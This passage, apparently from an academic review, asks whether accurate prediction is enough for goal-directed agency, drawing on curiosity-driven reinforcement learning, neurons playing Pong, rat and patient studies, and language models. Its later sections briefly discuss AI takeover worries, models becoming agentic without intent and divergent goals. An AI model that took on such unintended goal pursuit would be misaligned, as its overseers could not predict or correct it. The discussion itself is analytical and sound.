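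*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict every pixel, so it keeps earning a reward for watching, although the leaves don't matter to it. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after the usual example of a television that shows random noise.

The method can work well when the environment contains little randomness. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it in 54 environments, most of them video games. In the main tests, the agents received no points from the game and no signal when it ended. They were rewarded only for errors in predicting the results of their own actions. They scored better than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the images. Another agent, trained with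 more computing power, discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents scored well because game designers reward players with new things as they progress, so seeking novelty often earns points. In some games it did not, and the curious agent could score worse than random play.

The curious agents also avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen often enough to predict easily. The surprise-avoiding agent in Doom had sought death for the same reason. It received rewards for familiar situations, while the curious agents received them for unfamiliar ones, so prediction alone could not determine whether an agent would try to stay alive.

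Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-television problem in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the furthest room. The agent never found the goal with this reward alone, but typically learned to reach it every time once curiosity was added. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. The agent learned far more slowly, though some runs reached the goal consistently after long training.

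A more recent experiment measured how much this kind of distraction harms the predictive model itself. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, every cell always shows the same pattern. In the other half, the pattern changes at random on each visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how accurately the agent's model predicted the 450 cells with fixed patterns. The results below are averages over five runs:

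| What the agent received a reward for | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Its current prediction error | 7.11 |
| How much its error fell after one update | 2.94 |
| Visiting cells it had rarely seen | 5.59 |
| Error above the level it expected to remain after learning | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for its current error soon stopped visiting the predictable half. Its error was 7.11, no better than the 7.07 (√(200 × 0.25)) of a model that learned nothing and predicted mid-grey for every pixel. Because it sought out its own errors, it failed to learn patterns that an agent moving at random largely learned.

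The last row shows Bhaskara and Wang's solution. A second network, the critic, estimates how much error will remain in each cell however much the agent learns. The agent's reward is its current error minus this estimate. It gets no reward in a random cell where the error and the estimate are both 7.07, and a reward of 5 in a predictable cell with an error of 5 and an estimate of 0. This agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement.

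An earlier solution, random network distillation, measures novelty by how well one network predicts the output of another, fixed network. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that this method also drew its agent to a noisy television. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, it worked fairly well when it measured novelty from the agent's position (an error of 2.22) but failed when it used the pixels (6.84). The newer method did better in both comparisons, though Bhaskara and Wang have tried it only in this small grid.

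Their agent is a useful test of the sufficiency claim because it is rewarded only for improving its predictions. It has something like a goal, since it seeks out places where it can learn. But as its model improves, the reward approaches zero everywhere, and it would then have no reason to favour one cell over another, like the frozen-lake agent that had no preferences.

### When better predictions do not improve control

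These experiments rewarded agents for how predictable their surroundings were. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead earns a reward for some other task and uses a predictive model to plan. Bhaskara and Wang say the quality of this model limits how well such agents perform, because small errors build up over a plan. This would seem to imply that a more accurate model always produces better control.

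In model-based reinforcement learning, engineers usually train a model to predict the next state, then use it to choose actions that earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nathan Lambert and colleagues questioned whether better predictions lead to more reward. They scored models by the likelihood they gave to recorded state transitions and by the reward an agent earned when it planned with them. The two scores were not always correlated.

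Suppose a robot is crossing a carpeted room near a staircase, and 990 of its 1,000 recorded movements were on the carpet and 10 were at the top of the stairs. One model's predictions are off by 1 centimetre on the carpet and 30 centimetres at the stairs, so its average error is 1.29 centimetres. Another model's predictions are off by 2 centimetres everywhere. The first model is more accurate on average, but a robot that plans with it may fall down the stairs.

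Lambert and colleagues proposed giving some training data more weight than the rest. For the robot, this would mean giving extra weight to movements near the stairs, where errors matter only because a fall would interfere with its task. If its task were to test whether it could survive a fall, its designers might give extra weight to different movements. A perfect model would avoid this problem, since it would be right about both the carpet and the stairs. When a model makes errors, we can't tell from its average accuracy how useful it will be, because the task determines which errors are serious.

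### Models that are accurate where it matters

An agent that cannot model everything may do best to learn what researchers call an action-oriented model, which covers only what its actions require. Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley tested this in *Learning Action-Oriented Models through Active Inference* (2020), with a simulated bacterium that had to move up a chemical gradient. They compared agents that pursued only this goal, agents that only sought information, and active inference agents that did both.

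The agents that pursued only the goal learned models tailored to it, but some settled too early on a poor strategy, which Tschantz and colleagues call a bad bootstrap. For example, a bacterium that wrongly concludes that swimming forwards takes it away from food may stop doing so and never discover its mistake. The agents that sought only information learned more accurate and complete models, but needed more data because much of what they learned was irrelevant to finding food.

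The active inference agents avoided both problems. They explored enough to correct early mistakes, and their models stayed simple and biased towards what they needed to do. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that these models supported adaptive behaviour partly because they did not represent the environment accurately. The results support the view that prediction helps agency, but the researchers had given the bacterium its goal, and the agents with the most accurate models were not trying to reach food.

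*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) gives part of the idea a mathematical form. It treats both the environment and the agent's model as systems that produce observations over time, and examines when the two are equivalent. They may produce the same observations even if their internal structures differ. For instance, someone who modelled a quartz clock as a spring-driven one could predict the movement of its hands perfectly and still be wrong about how it works.

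The paper leaves action to future work, where this difference may matter, as with the barometer that predicts storms without causing them. The paper also says that a model is "only as good as the performance it enables" in pursuit of the agent's preferences. Accuracy here means being good enough to act on, which presupposes a goal.

In another recent simulation, Torresan and colleagues tested how much an agent needs to know about its own behaviour (*Active Inference for Action-Unaware Agents*, 2025). In Vance's account of movement, a copy of each command helps the brain predict how the movement will feel. Torresan and colleagues removed this advantage from some of their agents, which had to infer their actions from what they observed afterwards. In two navigation tasks, these agents performed about as well as those that knew which actions they had taken.

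This is a good result for active inference because it shows that an agent can plan its next move by inferring its past actions, without a direct record of them. Similarly, a person who has walked through a building while distracted by a phone call can work out from the room she is in which turns she must have taken. To choose the next turn, she also needs to know where she is going, which these agents got from their preferred outcomes.

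## Laboratory and clinical evidence: predicting without acting

Researchers can't read a brain's generative model directly, the way a programmer can read a simulated agent's goals in its code. To find out whether prediction can occur without organised agency in living systems, they have to measure what an animal or a person expects separately from what they do. This is difficult because researchers usually infer what a rat expects from its behaviour.

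### Neurons that return a ball

The most direct experimental support for a link between prediction and purposeful behaviour comes from neurons in a dish. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to block a moving ball. The neurons came from mouse embryos or human stem cells and grew on a chip covered with electrodes, with about a million cells per chip according to *Playing Brains*. Eight electrodes stimulated one region of the culture, and the place and frequency of the stimulation indicated where the ball was. Activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

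After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same signal together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned from the free energy principle that neurons should come to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable input. If so, this feedback should teach a culture to hit the ball without any other reward.

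They ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the average rally, the number of hits per miss, in the first five minutes and the last 15:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies over time |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 (9 cultures) | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 (11 cultures) | Yes |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 (20 cultures) | No |
| Chips with fluid but no cells | 80 (6 chips) | No |
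| Random noise in software | 38 (3 starting seeds) | No |

In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group. Extra paddle movement cannot explain this, because the paddle driven by noise moved the most and did no better than the other controls. For the human cultures, the reported statistics imply an average gain of about 0.9 standard deviations of the gains across sessions. This is a large effect, but part of it was recovery, since in the first five minutes these cultures did worse than chips with no cells. The reported p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ also overstates the certainty, because the analysis treated the 138 sessions as independent observations although they came from only 11 cultures.

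A further 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals, some received silence in place of both signals, and some received no feedback, so the ball bounced after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved over the session. The cultures that received silence did worse than those but better than the cultures with no feedback. Over three days of testing, the cultures did not improve significantly from one day to the next, so there is little evidence here that they formed anything as lasting as a plan.

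The results show that feedback matters, but not that its predictability matters. The signals after hits and misses also differed in length and frequency, and four seconds of irregular pulses might change connections between neurons for reasons unrelated to prediction. A better test would use signals that differ only in predictability. Another would deliver the unpredictable signal after hits instead of misses, which should lead the cultures to learn to miss if the theory is right.

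One of the paper's measurements also fits the theory poorly. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' responses as a stand-in for surprise, and it rose after unpredictable feedback, as they had predicted. But when adjusted for the number of spikes, it was even higher after silence. If avoiding surprise drove the learning, the cultures should have learned at least as much from silence as from the usual signals. Kagan and colleagues caution that the entropy inside a culture need not follow the unpredictability of the stimulus, which is fair but also weakens the evidence from the measurements that agreed with the theory.

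Even if the cultures did learn by avoiding unpredictable input, the researchers chose to make hitting the ball lead to predictable input. The cultures therefore resemble the simulated agents that played Tetris well because losing made the board unfamiliar. The experiment also did not measure how accurately any culture predicted the ball, so it cannot show that better predictors became better players.

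Most of the published criticism concerned the paper's language. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. A comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022) welcomed the work but called the results simple circuit responses. A post on the blog The NESS (2022) argued that Pong was only a metaphor, and that predictable stimulation had reinforced random firing that happened to go in the right direction. The last criticism matters most for the claim that accurate prediction is enough to produce organised agency, because a reinforced response can occur without any representation of a goal.

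Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a deliberately modest, technical sense. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require a consistent ranking of goals or a plan. They conceded that their introduction had omitted earlier work their critics cited, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

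A later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares such cultures with artificial reinforcement learners. It uses mouse and human cells to check that learning is reproducible across species and preparation methods. But it uses the same system, so it is a weaker check than a replication with different equipment and feedback.

### A taste that had always been unpleasant

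Unlike cultured neurons, rats have needs that an experimenter can easily change. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed what rats' bodies needed without changing what the rats had learned. They trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever appeared with a sound just before a tube delivered salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third.

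The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected them with drugs that create a strong appetite for salt. Laboratory rats almost never run short of salt, so this state was new to them. The next day the lever appeared without salt water, and the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time they saw it that day. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

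Later that day, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats the very salty water again. The rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste sugar. They did this 40 times as often as before. Several days later, once their bodies had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the salty water since.

Many models of learning cannot explain so sudden a change. In these models, a cue gains or loses value in small steps, as the animal compares the reward it expected with the one it received. A rat would therefore have to taste the salt in its new state, probably several times, before the lever became attractive. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, instead let the state of the body change the value of the cue when the animal meets it again. If we leave out rewards that come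 later, their rule is

V = r + ln κ

Here r is the value the rat has learned and κ reflects the present state of its body and brain. In an example with invented numbers, a lever has a learned value of −2. During training κ is 1, so the lever's value stays at −2. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 150, ln κ is about 5 and the lever's value rises to about 3. The rat now approaches the lever, although its memory of the lever has not changed.

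The rat needs to predict that salt follows the lever, since otherwise it would find that lever no more attractive than the one followed by nothing. But the rat made the same prediction when it avoided the salt lever and when it approached it two days later, so the prediction's accuracy cannot explain why it did one rather than the other.

A defender of predictive processing can answer that the rat was born with a prediction that its body will contain enough salt. The injections created a large prediction error, and the lever signalled a way to remove it. This explanation is good and fits the theory of optimistic priors well. But the rat had never been short of salt, so it could not have learned that salt would help. Evolution must have supplied that link, along with the prediction about its body.

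The experiment is better evidence about desire than about organised agency. During training, the salt arrived whatever the rat did, so gnawing the lever was not a way to get it. Robinson and Berridge also report that in earlier experiments, rats in a new state of salt hunger did not perform actions that would have obtained salt until they had tasted it again and found it pleasant. A cue can evidently become attractive before the animal can use the same knowledge to choose an action for its outcome.

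How the brain produces the change is also unclear. In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The lever and the salt appetite together raised Fos levels by up to 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and is involved in motivation. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in that region did not change salt appetite. The change in behaviour is therefore better established than any dopamine-based explanation of it.

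### Learning where the food is and going to get it

Experiments on dopamine try to separate learning about rewards from seeking them. Mice engineered to lack dopamine barely seek rewards, so an ordinary test cannot show whether they know where food is. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers gave such mice caffeine, which made them active without restoring their dopamine, and let them explore a T-shaped maze containing food. On a later day, the researchers restored dopamine with the drug L-dopa, and the mice showed that they had learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

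This is close to a case of prediction without pursuit, since an animal can learn accurate information about food when it would normally hardly seek any. However, the mice on caffeine did move through the maze and reach the food. The experiment shows that learning can survive without dopamine, but not that a completely passive animal would learn as well.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, had reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the literature and conducting a new study of dopamine-depleted animals. Other researchers disagree. Schultz's *Updating dopamine reward signals* refers to hundreds of studies in which impaired dopamine transmission harmed learning, including some in mice whose learning problems were distinct from performance problems. *Optogenetic activation of the ventral tegmental area-hippocampal pathway facilitates rapid adaptation*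 reports that destroying dopamine neurons in mice changed both learning and performance. The safest conclusion is that dopamine contributes to both learning and performance, and that some learning about rewards can occur without it.

Defenders of active inference often hold that dopamine helps to set precision. On this view, the mice had an accurate map of the maze but lacked enough confidence in the action of running to the food. If this is right, L-dopa could have made the mice seek food by raising the precision of a prediction about action, without improving their map.

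Repeated use of some drugs makes the dopamine system more sensitive. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that this increases "wanting", the pull that drugs and their cues exert, without increasing "liking", the pleasure drugs give. The paper also explains why the older idea that dopamine produces pleasure fits addiction badly. If dopamine caused pleasure, people with addictions should enjoy each dose more as their dopamine systems become more sensitive, and be able to take less, but this is not what happens.

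Animal studies support this distinction. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising dopamine makes rats work harder for food and lowering it makes them work less, but neither reliably changes the facial reactions that indicate pleasure. Robinson and Berridge suggest the mechanism they observed with salt could make drug cues even more powerful, because those cues already predict something pleasant, but they did not test this in people or with drugs.

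Wanting something and expecting to enjoy it are separable, which refutes the simple theory that people pursue whatever they predict they will enjoy. This is weaker evidence against predictive processing, which can explain the two as different predictions. A smoker might predict with high precision that she will light a cigarette after lunch, and correctly predict that she won't enjoy it. In that case, her forecast about pleasure is accurate but doesn't control what she does. Yon and colleagues mention a similar separation in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

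### Apathy as imprecise prediction

Apathy, a loss of goal-directed behaviour, is common after brain injury and in diseases such as Parkinson's. Akinetic mutism is far more severe: patients are awake but hardly speak or move of their own accord. Patients with either condition might still understand the world while doing little in it. But akinetic mutism alone cannot show that an accurate model has survived, because researchers have few ways to test how well a patient predicts when she barely responds.

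In *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes*, Hezemans, Wolpe and Rowe (2020) use active inference to explain apathy. They suggest that apathetic people predict the outcomes of their actions with too little precision, so the brain revises these predictions instead of acting to fulfil them. A thirsty man with apathy would then give up the prediction that he is about to drink, and stay in his chair.

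Researchers tested this with 47 healthy adults aged 18 to 35, excluding six of the 53 they recruited. Participants tried to make a ball stop on an on-screen target by pressing a sensor, and harder presses sent the ball further. In 320 of the 1,080 trials, the ball disappeared shortly after it set off, and participants had to mark where they thought it had stopped. These trials measured participants' expectations separately from their success in hitting the target.

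Participants overestimated how well they had done. If the ball stopped 100 pixels past the target, the average participant would have placed it only about 30 pixels past. For individuals, this distance ranged from 10 to 64 pixels. Hezemans and colleagues used these errors to estimate how precise each person's prior was, assuming it was centred on the target.

People who scored higher for apathy on the part of a questionnaire about starting and carrying out activities had less precise priors. The correlation was 0.37, so differences in precision accounted for about 14% of the variation in these scores. Precision did not correlate significantly with the total apathy score or with the parts about emotion and social motivation. These results give the theory only modest support. Hezemans and colleagues add that the study does not show whether imprecise priors cause apathy or result from it, and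 that patients may differ from healthy people.

The study supports a link between precision and motivation, but not the sufficiency claim. An accurate forecaster would expect the ball to land as far from the target as it usually had. Participants' priors were consistently narrower than their past performance justified, and a model in which people relied on their actual record explained their estimates much less well. Less precise priors were therefore closer to the truth. The more apathetic participants tended to have more realistic expectations of their performance, while the more active ones were overconfident.

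A reward of up to £1 also had an unexpected effect, making people's priors slightly less precise relative to performance. A target that took more effort made them more precise. Hezemans and colleagues describe rewarding outcomes as prior beliefs with relatively high precision, so one might have expected the reward to make priors more precise. They suggest that looser priors help people learn from their mistakes when money is at stake, and that overconfidence helps them when a task is hard. Both explanations are plausible, but if a reward can either raise or lower precision, researchers using the theory need to specify in advance which it will do.

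The task also bears on the objection that people can watch and correct a reach while making it. When participants could not see the ball, their estimates drifted towards the target, much as one would expect if the brain combined a goal with the evidence in a single estimate. People who can see their hand during a reach have much better evidence, so the blending of goals and beliefs may be real but limited, and strongest where evidence is poor. The brain could still keep a separate record of where the hand actually is.

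In *Noradrenergic deficits contribute to apathy in Parkinson's disease*, Hezemans, Wolpe and colleagues (2022) tested 17 patients with Parkinson's and 20 healthy people of similar age on a shorter version of the task. More apathetic people again gave their priors less weight (standardised coefficient −0.35, p = 0.028). However, the two groups did not differ in the average weight they gave the prior, which was 0.45 in patients and 0.48 in healthy participants on a scale from 0 (relying entirely on the evidence) to 1 (ignoring it). The patients were not severely apathetic, so the result may not apply to those who are.

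The same patients took the drug atomoxetine on one day and a placebo on another. Atomoxetine raises levels of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that may help set precision. The drug had no average effect on the weight of the prior, but it raised the weight more in patients with greater damage to the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline (the correlation between the drug's effect and the health of that region was −0.59). Hezemans and colleagues had predicted this pattern, which makes it more convincing, but the sample of 17 was small. They did not test whether the drug made patients more active in daily life.

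Apathy has other explanations. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* discusses the possibility that apathetic people learn too little from rewards or too much from effort. For example, a woman might remember how tiring her last walk was but not how much she enjoyed the view. In two studies of Parkinson's disease, apathetic patients moved towards rewards as vigorously as others, although the rewards affected them differently. A general loss of precision about movement would not easily explain their vigour, but another study found that apathy reduced vigour.

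Some patients also have difficulty producing actions without prompting from outside. Hezemans and colleagues (2020) describe a study in which such patients were initially biased towards responding but very slow to build up to a response. Hezemans and colleagues think a loss of precision could underlie this too. The finding at least suggests that a person can have a tendency towards an action and still have difficulty starting it.

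### Patients who can state the rule

Some people fail to act on goals even though they are not apathetic. In 1996, John Duncan and colleagues described goal neglect, in which people, including patients with frontal-lobe damage, can state a rule correctly but still not follow it. In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe damage who scored well on standard tests but were disorganised when carrying out simple shopping errands. Someone with this kind of problem might want to post a letter that day and know that the post office closes at noon, but spend the whole morning choosing bread.

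These cases concern keeping to plans, the third of the abilities that make up organised agency. The man may have the desire, and he knows what will happen if he is late, but he lacks something that makes the letter guide what he does next. Bratman gives intentions roughly this role.

A defender can say that the man's prediction of posting the letter has too little precision to compete with the sight of the bread. This is possible, and it would extend the precision account of apathy from starting one action to organising several. But the forgotten letter cannot be the only evidence of low precision, so researchers would need to measure precision separately, as Hezemans and colleagues tried to do with the hidden ball.

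A defender can also deny that these patients have accurate models. A patient who states a rule correctly has understood and remembered it and can use it in speech, but the processes controlling his movements may not use the same information. Yon and colleagues note that beliefs need not be sentences a person could say, and may include patterns of activity in the sensory systems. *Measuring anhedonia* similarly warns that people's reports about wanting, liking and learning cannot fully capture the unconscious parts of these processes. The man may describe the closing time correctly while the part of his brain that guides his walk predicts that he will stay near the bread for another hour.

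A high test score has similar limits. It shows that someone can solve certain problems when an examiner presents them one at a time and says when to begin. It is weak evidence of how well that person predicts what they will do over the next hour without prompting. Shallice and Burgess's patients are good evidence that intelligence, as tests measure it, is not enough for organised behaviour, but weaker evidence about accurate prediction.

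The claim that the man's model is inaccurate also needs evidence other than the unposted letter. An independent test could use predictions that don't depend on a stated rule or on his own errands. For example, he could watch a film of another shopper and press a button just before she broke a rule. If he did this as well as healthy people, it would show that he can do more than recite the rule.

Researchers could also ask patients to predict their own behaviour before they set out. A patient who expects to finish every errand but forgets half of them has an inaccurate model of herself, so a defender of predictive processing could reasonably hope that a better model would help. Another patient might correctly predict that she will forget half of them. Her prediction could help if it led her to write a list and set an alarm, but she would have to want the errands done and manage to set the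 alarm.

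## Language models: systems trained to predict

Language models are the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are first trained only to predict text, and their predictive accuracy is much easier to measure than a patient's. Writers on predictive processing therefore use them to test what prediction can produce by itself. However, the models people now use are a poor test because developers have also trained them in other ways.

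### How a model learns to predict text

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. It repeats this across a vast collection of text, mostly from the internet.

The scoring rule has to reward honest probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* why the score can't simply be the probability a model gave to the correct word. Suppose "She poured the tea into the" continues with "cup" 80% of the time and "pot" 20% of the time. Under that rule, honest probabilities would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a model that gave "cup" 100% would score 0.80, so the rule would reward exaggeration.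 Developers use the logarithm of the probability instead. Honest probabilities then score −0.50 on average, and a model that gives "cup" 99% scores −0.93. A model that gives "cup" 100% scores negative infinity the first time "pot" appears.

The negative of this score is the surprise, −ln p(o), in the formula for free energy. The first stage of training therefore reduces average surprise. It can do this directly, rather than by reducing an upper bound, because the model outputs the probability of each token. The text already exists, so the model cannot act to make it easier to predict, and training can lower the surprise only by changing the model. In active inference terms, this is perception without action.

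To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. A passage that begins as a detective story will probably continue with a detective hunting for a murderer, while one that begins as the murderer's diary will probably continue with the murderer hiding the evidence. The same model produces both, and may predict both equally well. Goal-directed behaviour can appear in the output of a system trained only to predict, because the people who wrote its training text had goals and described them. But the opening words determine which goal appears, and the training does not favour either one.

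### What later training adds

A model that has completed only this first stage may answer a question with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Developers next train it to predict good answers to instructions, using examples that people have chosen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. Developers also train many recent models on problems with checkable results, such as writing programs that have to pass tests. This training rewards a correct result even if it would be an improbable continuation of ordinary text.

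*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen3, a family of publicly available models. Accuracy rose faster with size in the versions trained to reason at length than in those trained only to follow instructions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the reasoning versions could write out their working before answering. Even so, current agents have had too much training besides prediction for their competence to show what prediction alone can produce.

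For many skills, reinforcement learning probably only brings out abilities the first stage created, since a model that couldn't program at all would rarely earn a reward for a working program. But when a model can continue both the detective's story and the murderer's diary, rewarding one kind of continuation makes the model favour it, which the first stage did not do.

### A weak loop from output to input

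*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are unusual active inference agents rather than passive predictors. Their output affects the world when people publish it, follow its advice or feed it into other software. Some of these effects show up in text on the internet, which later models are trained on. The main difference from an animal is that this feedback loop is slow and weak. An animal senses the results of its actions almost immediately, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, mostly on text that earlier models had not affected.

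Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways the loop could close. Developers might fail to filter a model's output from the next model's training data, might train new versions on conversations with users, or might update a model continuously as people respond to it. Each would give faster and richer feedback than the one before. They expect this feedback to make models more aware of themselves, and compare a model to a person watching dozens of security camera feeds who can find the one that shows her by waving a hand. They also predict that models will become more agentic and learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intends this.

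Whether a closed loop has this effect depends on how the program picks tokens. Suppose 60% of written explanations of fractions use a pizza and 40% use a cake, and a model predicts these shares accurately. Half of each new generation's training text comes from the model, and the other half keeps the previous generation's proportions. If the program picks each explanation as often as the model predicts it, the pizza's share stays at 60% on average. If it always picks the more likely one, the share rises to 80%, and then to 90% in the next round. The average surprise at the choice of example falls from 0.67 to 0.33 over the two rounds.

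The model was equally accurate in both cases. The second resembles active inference because the world came to match the predictions, but the model didn't choose pizza to make later text more predictable. Ordinary training fits a model to whatever text it receives and doesn't reward earlier output for changing that text. Developers could reward such changes, but this would add an objective.

Language models now get feedback on their actions sooner than they did in 2023. For example, in the software tests that Hägele and colleagues ran, agents could enter commands, read the results and continue for up to 250 messages. Such systems behave more like agents than the chatbots of 2023 did, as Kulveit and colleagues expected. But developers also rewarded many of these systems for completing tasks, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed to the change. A better test would give the same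 feedback to a model trained only on text and update it only to reduce its prediction errors.

### General knowledge and particular situations

The 2025 paper on adaptive control, which described crows finding new places to hide food, is less favourable to language models. It argues that although they can find abstract patterns, they are poor at turning a pattern back into an action that suits a particular situation. A ballet dancer who tries salsa can use her sense of balance and feel her partner's lead, while a language model may describe the steps correctly but has neither ability.

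The paper also discusses an image classifier that seemed to recognise animals but had learned to detect the blurred backgrounds common in animal photographs. This shows that a system can give right answers for the wrong reason. But the classifier had learned from labelled pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about systems trained to predict text.

The paper also illustrates what AI systems lack with the ARC tests, puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. But it reports that the first version became less useful for distinguishing people from machines once OpenAI's systems, using a lot of computing power, scored almost as well as people. This makes it hard to argue from these puzzles that a system needs a body to apply what it knows to new problems. The progress does not support the sufficiency claim either, because developers train such systems for much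 more than prediction.

The paper argues more convincingly that an animal's needs and surroundings determine which mistakes matter. In the first stage of a language model's training, the text determines what counts as a mistake, and the score penalises any two tokens with the same predicted probability equally, even if one names a poison and the other is a comma.

### Copying ordinary conduct

William Ratoff has argued that predictive agents would be safer than many people fear, because most human behaviour is fairly moral and includes no attempt to take over the world. On his account, an agent that learned from records of this behaviour and acted only to keep its prediction errors low would behave in much the same way.

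One reply is that such an agent would be safe but not very useful. People want advanced AI to do things they cannot do themselves, and an agent that stuck to ordinary conduct would not do them, so developers would have a reason to add other goals. Another reply is that predictive processing describes a way of reducing errors without specifying what the predictions are compared with. An agent that compares its predictions with a record of human behaviour will imitate people. With the same method, it can pursue any goal its designers choose if it instead compares the present state of the world with the state they want.

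Ratoff's imitator would get its goals from the people it copied, and accurate copying would not always make those goals consistent. Suppose a town's shoppers are divided equally among the three fruit rankings from the earlier example, based on taste, health and cost. Each shopper has consistent preferences, but an agent that accurately predicted a random shopper and always made the most likely choice would have the same circular preferences as the forecaster.

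A better model could infer from earlier choices which kind of shopper it was imitating and keep to that shopper's ranking. Greater accuracy would make the agent more consistent, which is a point in favour of prediction. But the ranking would still belong to whichever shopper the agent was copying, and it could change with the next conversation.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering means bringing about some outcomes rather than others. Minds with the same information tend to make the same predictions as they improve, because their predictions are checked against the same reality. But minds that steer well may still aim for different outcomes, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war.

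They support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. Roughly, it implies that any agent that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them. This again is the Humean separation of belief and desire. The theorem concerns agents that already choose efficiently, so it does not show that a good predictor will become such an agent.

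Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the separation between predictions and goals with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If he later refuses them when he could get them easily, he misses out on grapes he wanted because his earlier failure changed his prediction of their taste. He would have done better to keep his prediction separate from his goal.

However, they do not think this makes a pure predictor safe, because good prediction involves some steering. A physicist who wants to predict how a material will behave may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that she needs stronger magnets, and change her plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a small act of steering. On this view, a system that became good enough at prediction would have to plan and adapt to find things out.

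This is probably the best argument that accurate prediction produces organised agency, since it does not rely on optimistic priors or a need for food or warmth. It applies most clearly to a predictor that can collect its own evidence. During the first stage of training, a language model receives text in whatever order its developers supply it, though it might still learn to organise its internal calculations. A more basic limit is that the system steers only in order to predict, so it would lose its purpose once it had nothing left to learn, like the frozen-lake agent without preferences.

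### Correct turns from an incorrect map

A network can also predict well in familiar conditions without an accurate model of what it is predicting. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always predicted legal turns. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others. In one test, closing 1% of the streets reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%.

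In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of simulated planets, which it did accurately. When they trained it further to calculate the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Without a consistent law of gravity, it would be hard to work out how a rocket engine would change an orbit.

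Both results show that a network can predict its input accurately without accurately modelling the structure of the world. A defender of the sufficiency claim can fairly reply that these networks were not accurate enough, because a network with a correct map would have handled the detours. But a network with a perfect map of New York would still need a destination, which the taxi experiment supplied for each journey.

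### Whether better models fail more consistently

Hägele and colleagues studied what happens when language models make mistakes. A model that pursued the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a disorganised one should fail in different ways. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

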